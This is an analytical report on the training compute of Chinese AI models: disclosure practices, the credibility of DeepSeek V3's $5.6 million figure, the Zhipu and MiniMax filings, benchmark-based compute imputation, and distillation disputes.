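Meituan is the exception. The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, citing the company's statement, reports that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips ("more than 50,000" in TechRadar). The newsletter's account of the model card describes the machines as "AI ASIC superpods", which are large groups of tightly linked chips designed for AI. None of these accounts identifies the chips' maker. Readers can't convert the chip count into FLOP without the chip's peak performance and the length of the run, and they can't use the downloadable weights to confirm where the chips came from.

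The examples of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan don't establish whether disclosure has shrunk across the industry since 2024. DeepSeek now discloses less about hardware at the front of its reports, but as much as before about parameters and tokens. Moonshot put K2's token count in the abstract of a technical report and left K3's off a model card, but the comparison isn't fair because cards are usually shorter. Meituan's chip claim suggests that disclosure has grown.

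### Post-training

After learning from a large body of text, a model goes through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. The token counts in the table exclude post-training, so every compute figure there is too low by an unknown amount.

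Developers describe their post-training methods at length. DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. Zhipu put GLM-5 through three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, longer tasks with tools, and general use. These descriptions show that the work was substantial, but they don't give the amount of compute it used.

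Learning from a token takes about six FLOP per active parameter, and generating it first adds about two more. If V4-Pro generated and learned from roughly 760 billion tokens, little more than 2 percent of the number used in its pre-training, this would add 3 × 10^23 FLOP and take the total past 10^25. Training several expert models would make that threshold even easier to cross.

The details that developers disclose are hard to convert into compute estimates. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's full report, the company trained nine teacher models for K3 and created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which a model practises tasks. If each sandbox produced 10,000 tokens of training material, the reinforcement learning took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or ten times that if each produced 100,000. Some of the sandboxes were used for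 evaluation, which would lower the figure, but Moonshot's reported total doesn't count them separately.

### What two stock-market filings revealed

The best evidence on Chinese spending came from the listing documents of Zhipu and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of language and video models. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the documents stated how much they had spent on computing for research and development. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those sums with the estimated cost of the models the companies released.

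| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |

A final training run is the one that produces the released model. The remaining money pays for experiments, synthetic data, and models the company never releases. The two Chinese totals come from filings, while OpenAI's is an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

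Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database, matching the spending to models released about three months later, and converted it:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with 15 to 35 percent utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For GLM-5, which Zhipu released after the period covered by its filing, these assumptions give 5.5 to 12.8 million GPU-hours and a cost of $8 million to $38 million. So even when the FLOP count is known, the cost estimate can vary almost fivefold.

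The percentages in the table are uncertain for the same reason. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, and the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs. They also leave out models that companies sold directly to customers without releasing them publicly. They think this matters little, since the largest models were probably public or shared a base with public ones.

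A listed company's filings are firmer evidence than a developer's statement about a single run, because an auditor examines the accounts and the company can face legal consequences for misstating them. The filings report everything the company paid for computing in the period, including failed runs and experiments that led nowhere. A self-reported training cost usually covers only the successful run, often at an assumed rental price, and no outsider checks it. However, audited spending doesn't show how many operations the money bought or which model they went into. A company could accurately report both a $6 million run and $200 million in annual computing costs.

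Even an audited figure can be incomplete. MiniMax rents all of its research computing, so its bills should cover the full cost. Zhipu also owns and leases some equipment, but the $216 million includes only fees paid to outside computing services. Zhipu therefore spent more than that, and the 12.3 percent is too high if the estimate for the final runs is right.

The filings show that most of MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending on research computing went to work that model databases don't record. OpenAI's share of unrecorded spending was at least as large. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Zhipu on total R&D compute, but only about 15 and 18 times as much on final training runs. A database that records only released models therefore makes the two Chinese companies look closer to OpenAI than they were.

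That conclusion rests on three companies and slightly different periods, and it is about spending rather than compute. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually run at lower utilisation than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP was probably higher than their share of spending. They suggest that a company behind the leaders can skip some experiments by learning from others' results, which would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Zhipu's.

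### Closed models, Chinese and American

MiniMax published little about its video generator, Hailuo 02. The model brought in much of the company's income, so its training run was probably large, but Denain and Wu could only place the training cost between $5 million and $51 million. If they exclude the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs drops from 22.6 to 12.2 percent. This one model therefore accounts for most of the apparent difference between MiniMax and Zhipu.

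Without a model's weights, outsiders can't be sure even of its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to infer size from how many facts a model can reproduce. For the GLM models whose size was public, its estimates were too high by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The paper's table lists no size for GLM-5-turbo or GLM-5.2. Their developer may disclose size for some releases and not others, or the table may have left out public figures.

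OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish little about how they train their flagship models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute in 2023, so Epoch AI still rates its compute estimate for the model as "Speculative". V4-Pro and GLM-5 are far better documented than the American models they compete with.

The fairest comparison is between models of the same kind. Meta disclosed enough about its open-weight Llama 2-70B for Epoch AI to estimate the training compute in two ways, from the hardware used and from the number of operations implied by the model's design. The 2026 Chinese reports allow only the second method. For closed American flagship models, the developer's own figures usually allow neither. Whether a company releases weights seems to predict how much it discloses better than its nationality does.

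Chinese disclosure thus has different gaps from American disclosure. Outsiders know within a modest margin how much computation went into training V4-Pro, but have little idea which hardware was used. They don't know the computation for a closed American model, but they can often learn something about the hardware, because most of the data centres that Epoch AI follows by satellite are American. Model databases will therefore record training computation better for China's open-weight models than for closed American ones, while hardware databases will cover the United States better. For a closed Chinese flagship, both the computation and the hardware could be poorly documented.

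### Why developers publish, and why they don't

Some developers say why they publish. Zhipu says it released GLM-5 to the community to advance the field. DeepSeek gives a similar reason for describing two techniques that stopped V4's training from becoming unstable, even though it doesn't fully understand why they work. DeepSeek also lists what it learned from writing software for current chips, with suggestions about bandwidth, power and communication, in the hope that manufacturers will build hardware that suits its models better.

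Companies' announcements leave little doubt that they want prestige, though they rarely say so. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), presents K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* also boasts of the model's size in its headline. The total parameter count serves this purpose well because it is the largest number available, which may be why it appears everywhere while GPU-hours don't.

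Open-source custom probably matters too. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's method for handling long texts in GLM-5, and Moonshot's K3 builds on several DeepSeek designs. A company that uses others' reports has some reason to publish its own. This could also explain which details companies publish, since a rival's engineers can reuse a network design but gain much less from knowing how many hours it took to train. Companies may also publish to help them recruit, because technical reports credit engineers by name, but none of these companies gives this as a reason.

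The clearest explanation for secrecy comes from an American company, OpenAI, which cited competition and safety when it withheld details about GPT-4. Competition presumably discourages disclosure by Chinese companies too, especially those that sell access to closed models. MiniMax may have another reason to say little about its data, because Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

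Western readers are most likely to suspect that Chinese developers leave out the chip type because of export controls. A company that trained on restricted American chips would have an obvious reason not to name them, and one that bought its chips legally might still worry that naming them would lead the US government to cut off its supply. No statement from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot confirms this explanation. A missing chip type is therefore weak evidence of smuggled hardware.

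The controls can also encourage disclosure. The Next Web interprets Meituan's announcement as a direct response to them, and a company that has managed without Nvidia chips has good reason to say so. If companies disclose their chips only when they are Chinese, the public record will exaggerate the share of Chinese training done on domestic hardware. This wouldn't change the operation count, but an analyst who used the reported chips to estimate national capacity would start from an unrepresentative sample.

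Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed their computing bills in order to sell shares, which suggests that developers may publish figures to raise money from investors that they wouldn't publish for the sake of reputation or custom. The same may soon happen in the United States. Denain and Wu expect OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to go public, and OpenAI's filings could replace the estimate of its spending with an audited figure.

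## Is the training cost that DeepSeek reported for V3 credible?

The best-known training cost from any Chinese developer is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024. The figure became famous a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, many people decided that China had caught up.

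DeepSeek's figure is credible as the price of renting the chips for V3's final training run, which is what DeepSeek said it measured. No outsider has confirmed it, and it excludes the cost of the research that made the run possible.

### What DeepSeek reported

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the training cost down by stage. The second stage, context extension, trains the model to handle longer texts.

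| Stage | GPU-hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, on which pre-training would have taken 54 days. The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, so it probably never paid it. The total would be between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for the same chip. The number of GPU-hours is therefore a better measure of the run's size than the dollar figure.

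DeepSeek also said that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one feature of a model to see how much it matters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), describes some of this work. Before the final run, the engineers tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

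DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by distillation from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training probably exclude that model's training too. The R1 that DeepSeek eventually released took about 41,000 GPU-hours in its last phase alone.

### Checking the hours against the model

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek says it used 14.8 trillion tokens for pre-training. The usual formula gives:

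6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 2.664 million pre-training hours are 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and the speeds and percentages in Zhao and colleagues' paper imply the same value. V3's utilisation was therefore about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak.

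The H800's peak 8-bit speed is less certain. Denain and Wu use 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s in their appendix, which would make V3's utilisation 23 percent. But they also write that the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, whose 8-bit peak is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and that speed would make the utilisation 17 percent. The higher peak is probably right for DeepSeek's chips, because SemiAnalysis also describes the H800 and H100 as equal in computing power.

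A utilisation of 35 percent is unremarkable. It falls within Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 percent for large runs, though it is at the top of the 15 to 35 percent that Denain and Wu assumed for the H800, which moves data more slowly than the H100. According to Zhao and colleagues, the links between H800s in the same machine run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100, so DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and had the chips calculate while data was in transit.

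V3's training also used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic, which makes 35 percent of the 16-bit peak easier to reach. The percentage is lower when measured against the 8-bit peak, but that isn't suspicious either, because parts of the model still used 16-bit numbers and the chips spent time converting between formats.

The formula slightly understates the computation required, giving 222 billion FLOP per token. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion because they include operations that depend on the length of the text. This raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and utilisation to 39 percent, which is the figure they report. They also report 44 percent, which counts some operations that the model can skip. Comparing utilisation figures from different companies requires knowing which convention each one used.

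The same paper shows why the run was cheap. Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times as much as V3, because it uses all its parameters for every token. Most of V3's low cost therefore comes from its design, which anyone can inspect by downloading the weights.

### What the check can't detect

Outsiders can confirm V3's parameters from the weights, but they have to take DeepSeek's word for the tokens and the hours. Suppose that one or both of those numbers were really twice as high:

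| Tokens | Pre-training GPU-hours | Training compute | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8 trillion (reported) | 2.66 million (reported) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| 14.8 trillion | 5.33 million | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 17% |
| 29.6 trillion | 2.66 million | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 69% |
| 29.6 trillion | 5.33 million | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |

Only the 69 percent figure would look wrong, and even that isn't strictly impossible with 8-bit arithmetic. The 17 percent figure would look like the result of a badly run cluster. If DeepSeek had halved both numbers, the check would give the same result as if it had reported the true ones.

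DeepSeek may have calculated its reported total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours from the cluster's normal speed instead of adding up the hours in its logs. The total is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by DeepSeek's stated rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. If so, it leaves out time lost to broken hardware, and the true hours could be somewhat higher without any dishonesty. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model, so it repeated little work for that reason, but Zhao and colleagues describe crashed machines as a common cause of costly restarts in long runs.

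The check therefore comes down to whether an H800 could process about 5.6 million of V3's tokens an hour. Zhao and colleagues report a matching speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, at which 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.67 million GPU-hours. Their paper also comes from DeepSeek, so it isn't independent confirmation. However, DeepSeek has released its code for 8-bit arithmetic and for exchanging data between chips. Engineers elsewhere could use it to test whether the speed is achievable, but such a test couldn't show how many tokens DeepSeek used.

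If the cost and chip count that DeepSeek reported are false, they are probably too low. A low cost makes the company look efficient, and a low chip count attracts less attention from US officials. DeepSeek had less obvious reason to overstate either figure.

Two critics with good reason to attack the figure accepted it, at least as a description of the final run. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that he took it "at face value", although he noted that nobody outside DeepSeek could verify the token count. SemiAnalysis objected to what the figure left out but didn't offer a different number of GPU hours. Neither had seen DeepSeek's logs, so their acceptance shows only that the figure seemed reasonable to people who know what training costs.

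Amodei also argued that the figure was reasonable. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be behind the best American models of a year earlier by a factor of about two in training cost. A cost one-eighth of theirs would therefore be normal. Eight times V3's reported cost is about $45 million, which is consistent with the "a few $10M's" that he said his company spent training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is rough, since he gave no exact figure for Sonnet and his fourfold rate was a guess, but it makes the $5.6 million look much less extraordinary.

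Policy research has since repeated the numbers without the caveats. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how chips could help verify what people use them for, repeats the figure of 2,048 chips and gives the duration as 56 days, without mentioning that DeepSeek is the only source for both.

### The cost of the research

The best-known challenge to the $6 million figure is SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. The estimate covers around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. The companies use them for trading, research and answering users' queries as well as for training.

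The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures can both be right, because the first is the cost of buying equipment that lasts for years and the second is the cost of renting a small part of it for eight weeks. At SemiAnalysis's average of roughly $32,000 a chip, buying the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost about $66 million, compared with $5.6 million to rent them for the run.

Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline "wrong" and compared it to quoting one part from a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product. That is a fair criticism of the headlines. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim "misleading" because it omitted research and experiments. That criticism is less fair, because DeepSeek had stated the omission in the same paragraph as the total.

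The cost of the research is still unknown. Patel and colleagues give the example of multi-head latent attention, the technique that reduces the memory V3 needs for long texts, which took a team several months to develop. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of research computing budgets. If V3's run took a similar share, the computing for the whole project cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, similarly suggests that a final run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's compute.

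That range comes from other companies, and DeepSeek may differ from them. Its engineers describe trying ideas on small models first and making only minimal adjustments at full scale, which would keep research costs down. But a job advertisement that Patel and colleagues cite offered staff unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips.

A better figure may become available if DeepSeek lists its shares. The company has begun preparing to do so and may file as soon as this year, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax included spending from 2024, the year DeepSeek trained V3. If DeepSeek's prospectus follows theirs, it will give an audited figure for research computing that year, though the figure would cover all the company's research and not only the work behind V3.

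### How many chips, and were they legal?

Estimates of DeepSeek's hardware around the time of V3 differ widely. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 50,000 chips included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were presumably H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and some of these may still have been on order. Participants in a Chinese discussion that Geopolitechs published as *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* thought the total was much lower, at about 10,000 older A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s.

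Neither side published an inventory. The A100s are the best-documented part of the fleet, since 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) had already described a High-Flyer supercomputer with about 10,000 of them. Even the lowest estimate includes more H800s than the 2,048 that DeepSeek says it used for V3, so the size of the fleet can't show whether the run took place as reported. A larger fleet would have made a larger run possible, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek carried one out.

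Some of the confusion came from misnaming the chips. Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and later corrected this to 50,000 Hopper chips of three types, including the H20. The H20 is much less suited to training, so counting all 50,000 as H100s would overstate DeepSeek's capacity.

Whether DeepSeek bought its chips legally is a separate question. The US allowed sales of the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought V3's cluster legally before then. The US has barred sales of the H100 to China since the chip's release. In an essay calling for stricter export controls, Amodei argued that if DeepSeek has any H100s, they must have been smuggled. He relied on SemiAnalysis for the chip counts.

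A US House of Representatives committee alleged in April 2025 that DeepSeek was using tens of thousands of restricted chips. In June, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because the officials described the chips DeepSeek had access to and Nvidia described the chips DeepSeek used. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in its answer, and the officials gave no evidence that the public could check.

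Zhao and colleagues, who are engineers at DeepSeek, have written briefly about the controls. The network they built for V3 could have connected 16,384 chips, but they write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand. Their account supports the reported cluster size and gives a reason for it, but doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek had elsewhere.

If the officials are right, DeepSeek may have broken the law or benefited from someone else breaking it. The estimate of V3's training compute would stay the same, because the H100 and the H800 do arithmetic at the same peak speed, and counting operations from the model's design doesn't depend on the chip.

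### What DeepSeek later disclosed about R1

DeepSeek didn't give a training cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company was hiding how many chips it had. In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. Its supplementary material listed the cost as $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

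R1's last phase ran for 80 hours on 512 H800s, which comes to only about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!* reports that DeepSeek had also trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, for 198 hours on the same number of chips, though the online article's headline wrongly gives the cost as $2 million. The two runs together cost about $285,000, which leaves about $9,000 for other work, perhaps preparing training data.

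The $294,000 for R1 doesn't include the cost of training V3, the model it started from, as Scientific American notes. DeepSeek reported about $5.6 million for V3, so the two add up to about $5.9 million. Headlines that gave only the smaller number made R1 look as if it had cost about a twentieth of that total.

In the same material, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, and said it had used them to prepare experiments on a smaller model. The H800 runs account for nearly all of the $294,000, so that figure probably excludes the A100 work, just as the V3 figure excludes earlier research. The admission also shows that the chips DeepSeek names for a final run aren't all the chips it used. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer bought its A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions, so the admission isn't evidence of smuggling.

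If the disclosure is accurate, R1 added little compute to V3. The two runs took about 142,000 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, and at the 5 to 20 percent utilisation that Denain and Wu give in their main text, the runs performed between 2.5 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, at most 3 percent of V3's total. They used 512 chips, only a quarter of V3's cluster, which counts against SemiAnalysis's suspicion. However, the numbers come from DeepSeek, and journal reviewers can question them but don't normally inspect a company's computing logs.

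### The leaked remarks of 2026

A transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors in the company's first outside funding round circulated online in July 2026. People quickly used it as evidence about DeepSeek's hardware.

There is good evidence that the meeting happened. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described a four-hour investor meeting on 18 June, about a month before the transcript spread. Fan and Li reported for Bloomberg that DeepSeek had paused a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. Their sources were anonymous, but Liang would be less likely to react this way if the reports were entirely made up.

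The wording is much less certain. Bloomberg hadn't verified the transcript, and DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to its questions. Despite its title, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates only selected answers, and it includes a disclaimer that the speaker hasn't confirmed the recording.

Cunningham instead tested whether the technical claims made sense. In the transcript, Liang puts DeepSeek's allocation of Huawei chips at roughly 16,000 and treats them as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips. Cunningham found the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running finished models but too generous to Huawei for training large ones. This makes the remark more believable, but anyone who knew the chips well could have written it.

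The remarks add almost nothing about V3. The Huawei allocation describes DeepSeek's position in 2026, more than a year after the V3 run, and so does the "20,000-GPU fleet" in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026). That fleet is well below SemiAnalysis's 50,000, but this doesn't mean the higher count was wrong, because the fleet could have changed in between and the two counts may not include the same types of chip.

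In The Low Down's translation, Liang is quoted as saying that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, an expense that GPU-hours don't capture. But he also says that Chinese companies had only been doing such work seriously for about half a year, so it can't have been a large part of V3's cost. He also says that exploratory research needs very few chips. If that was already true in 2024, DeepSeek's experiments may have cost less than the comparison with OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax suggests. However, Liang was talking to investors and might have wanted to sound frugal.

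### What this means for V3's database entry

For a model like V3, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, which gives the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP worked out above. Adding the length-dependent operations and the two later training stages would raise this to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, if those stages ran at the same speed as pre-training. Both figures are well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The token count is the only disputed point that could change this estimate much. The rental price, the $1.6 billion in servers and the legality of the chips don't enter the calculation. If DeepSeek used twice as many tokens as it reported, the true figure would be 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, still within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for a Confident estimate. DeepSeek would have to have used more than three times the tokens it reported for the estimate to fall outside that margin or for V3 to cross the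 European threshold.

The database has separate fields for chip type, number of chips and training time, and for V3 all three values come solely from DeepSeek. Someone who used them to estimate how much hardware the company owned would get about 2,000 chips, less than a sixth of the lowest outside estimate.

R1 can cause the opposite error. Its figure should already include V3's compute, so adding the two rows would count that compute twice and give about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, double what the training took.

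The experiments behind V3 have no database entry, and neither do those of OpenAI, Zhipu or MiniMax. This gap would matter for a treaty that limited all AI computing rather than just final training runs.

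## How is training compute estimated when the developer reports none?

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, analysts can still estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI used this method, called benchmark imputation, for several models on its mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus.

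### From scores to compute

Epoch AI's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect scores on tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), both for models with known compute and for the models in question.
2. For each test, fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the known models' scores and compute.
3. Find the compute at which each curve reaches the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results from all the tests.

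A sigmoid can be written as:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the power of ten of the training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50 percent, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives the third step:

x = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

If an invented test has m = 24 and k = 2, models score 50 percent at 10^24 FLOP and 88 percent at 10^25. Raising the score from 50 to 52 percent increases the compute estimate by about a tenth, while raising it from 96 to 98 percent more than doubles the estimate. A test that strong models have nearly mastered therefore gives an imprecise estimate of their compute. Taking the median across tests limits the effect of any one such test.

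The estimate also depends on the choice of reference models, because developers get better at training and a newer model usually needs less compute for the same score. Epoch AI allowed for this by keeping only reference models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It still chose not to estimate compute this way for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because the result would probably have been too high.

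Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their score comes from computation done after training. For example, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139.4 in April 2025 and its reasoning version scored 145.3 in July, yet Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both, 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the exclusion covers most of the models whose compute anyone would want to estimate in 2026.

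### How large the errors are

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated them from the rest.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

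Across all the models, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimates for the three Chinese models were all too high, and the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B wrongly placed it above the European threshold.

Efficient training produces this kind of error. If a developer gets more ability out of each FLOP than the developers of the reference models did, the compute estimate read from the curve will be too high. DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model built to save computation, has the largest error of the four.

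Three cases don't establish a general bias against Chinese models, though. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the estimates for all three would be too high one time in eight. Two of the three models also come from the same company, and all three are open-weight, while the method is mainly needed for closed models.

Another of Epoch AI's tests makes nationality look less important. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, the estimate was about three times the true figure for the middle-sized model (2.0 × 10^25 against 6.3 × 10^24) and half the true figure for the smallest. The estimate for the 405B model went from too low to slightly too high. So the method can substantially overestimate an American model's compute, and its estimate for the same model can be too high or too low depending on which other models are used to fit the curve.

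For its January 2025 study of how fast Chinese training runs were growing, Epoch AI imputed compute for 11 models but kept the figures out of its database because they were more speculative than the rest. Including them barely changed the study's results. The later list of models above 10^25 FLOP does include imputed figures, among them 3.6 × 10^25 for GLM-4-Plus. If that estimate were off by as much as DeepSeek-V2's, the true figure would be 7.8 × 10^24, too low for the list.

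More recent models fit a single curve badly. xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have almost identical scores on the Capabilities Index (138.7 and 138.5), but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used nearly 100 times as much training compute (3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 3.6 × 10^24).

### Distillation

Distillation adds another error, because the student model gains ability that came from compute spent on the teacher. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. On the invented test above, a rise of that size would look like a sixfold increase in training compute. If the student had 7 billion parameters and each example was 5,000 tokens long, the extra training would take only about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP,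 less than 1 percent of the compute needed to pre-train such a model on a trillion tokens.

DeepSeek trained the teacher in that case, so a national total would still include the teacher's compute. If the teacher is an American model, imputation counts an American company's compute as Chinese. The formula based on parameters and tokens avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on where the tokens came from.

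In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Freifeld, 2026). By September, its figure for Alibaba was 151 million, and its total for five Chinese companies was more than 180 million. The later Alibaba figure may include the earlier one, so the two shouldn't be added.

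Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to act against them, so its counts deserve some caution. But there is also evidence from China. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe researchers using American models to write answers and code for training smaller ones.

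Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department in July that distillation was a standard technique. Beijing has publicly rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the accusation a product of "technological hegemony anxiety". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published. Much of this dispute is about whether distillation is legitimate, but compute estimates depend on how much of it happened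 and how much it helped.

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, there is no agreed way to decide what share of the teacher's training compute to add to the student's total. The student benefits mostly from that training, but the number of exchanges can only be used to estimate the compute spent generating the answers. At 5,000 tokens each, 151 million exchanges would come to about 0.76 trillion tokens. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters could generate them with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is small next to a large training run.

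The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates the benefit of distillation in months. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute starts from the top American laboratories' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which should put them about 13 months ahead, based on how ability has grown with compute in the past. The institute thinks distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours describes the benefit as equivalent to having four times as many chips. This matches the institute's estimate if the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, because half the lead then corresponds to the square root of 16, or four times the compute.

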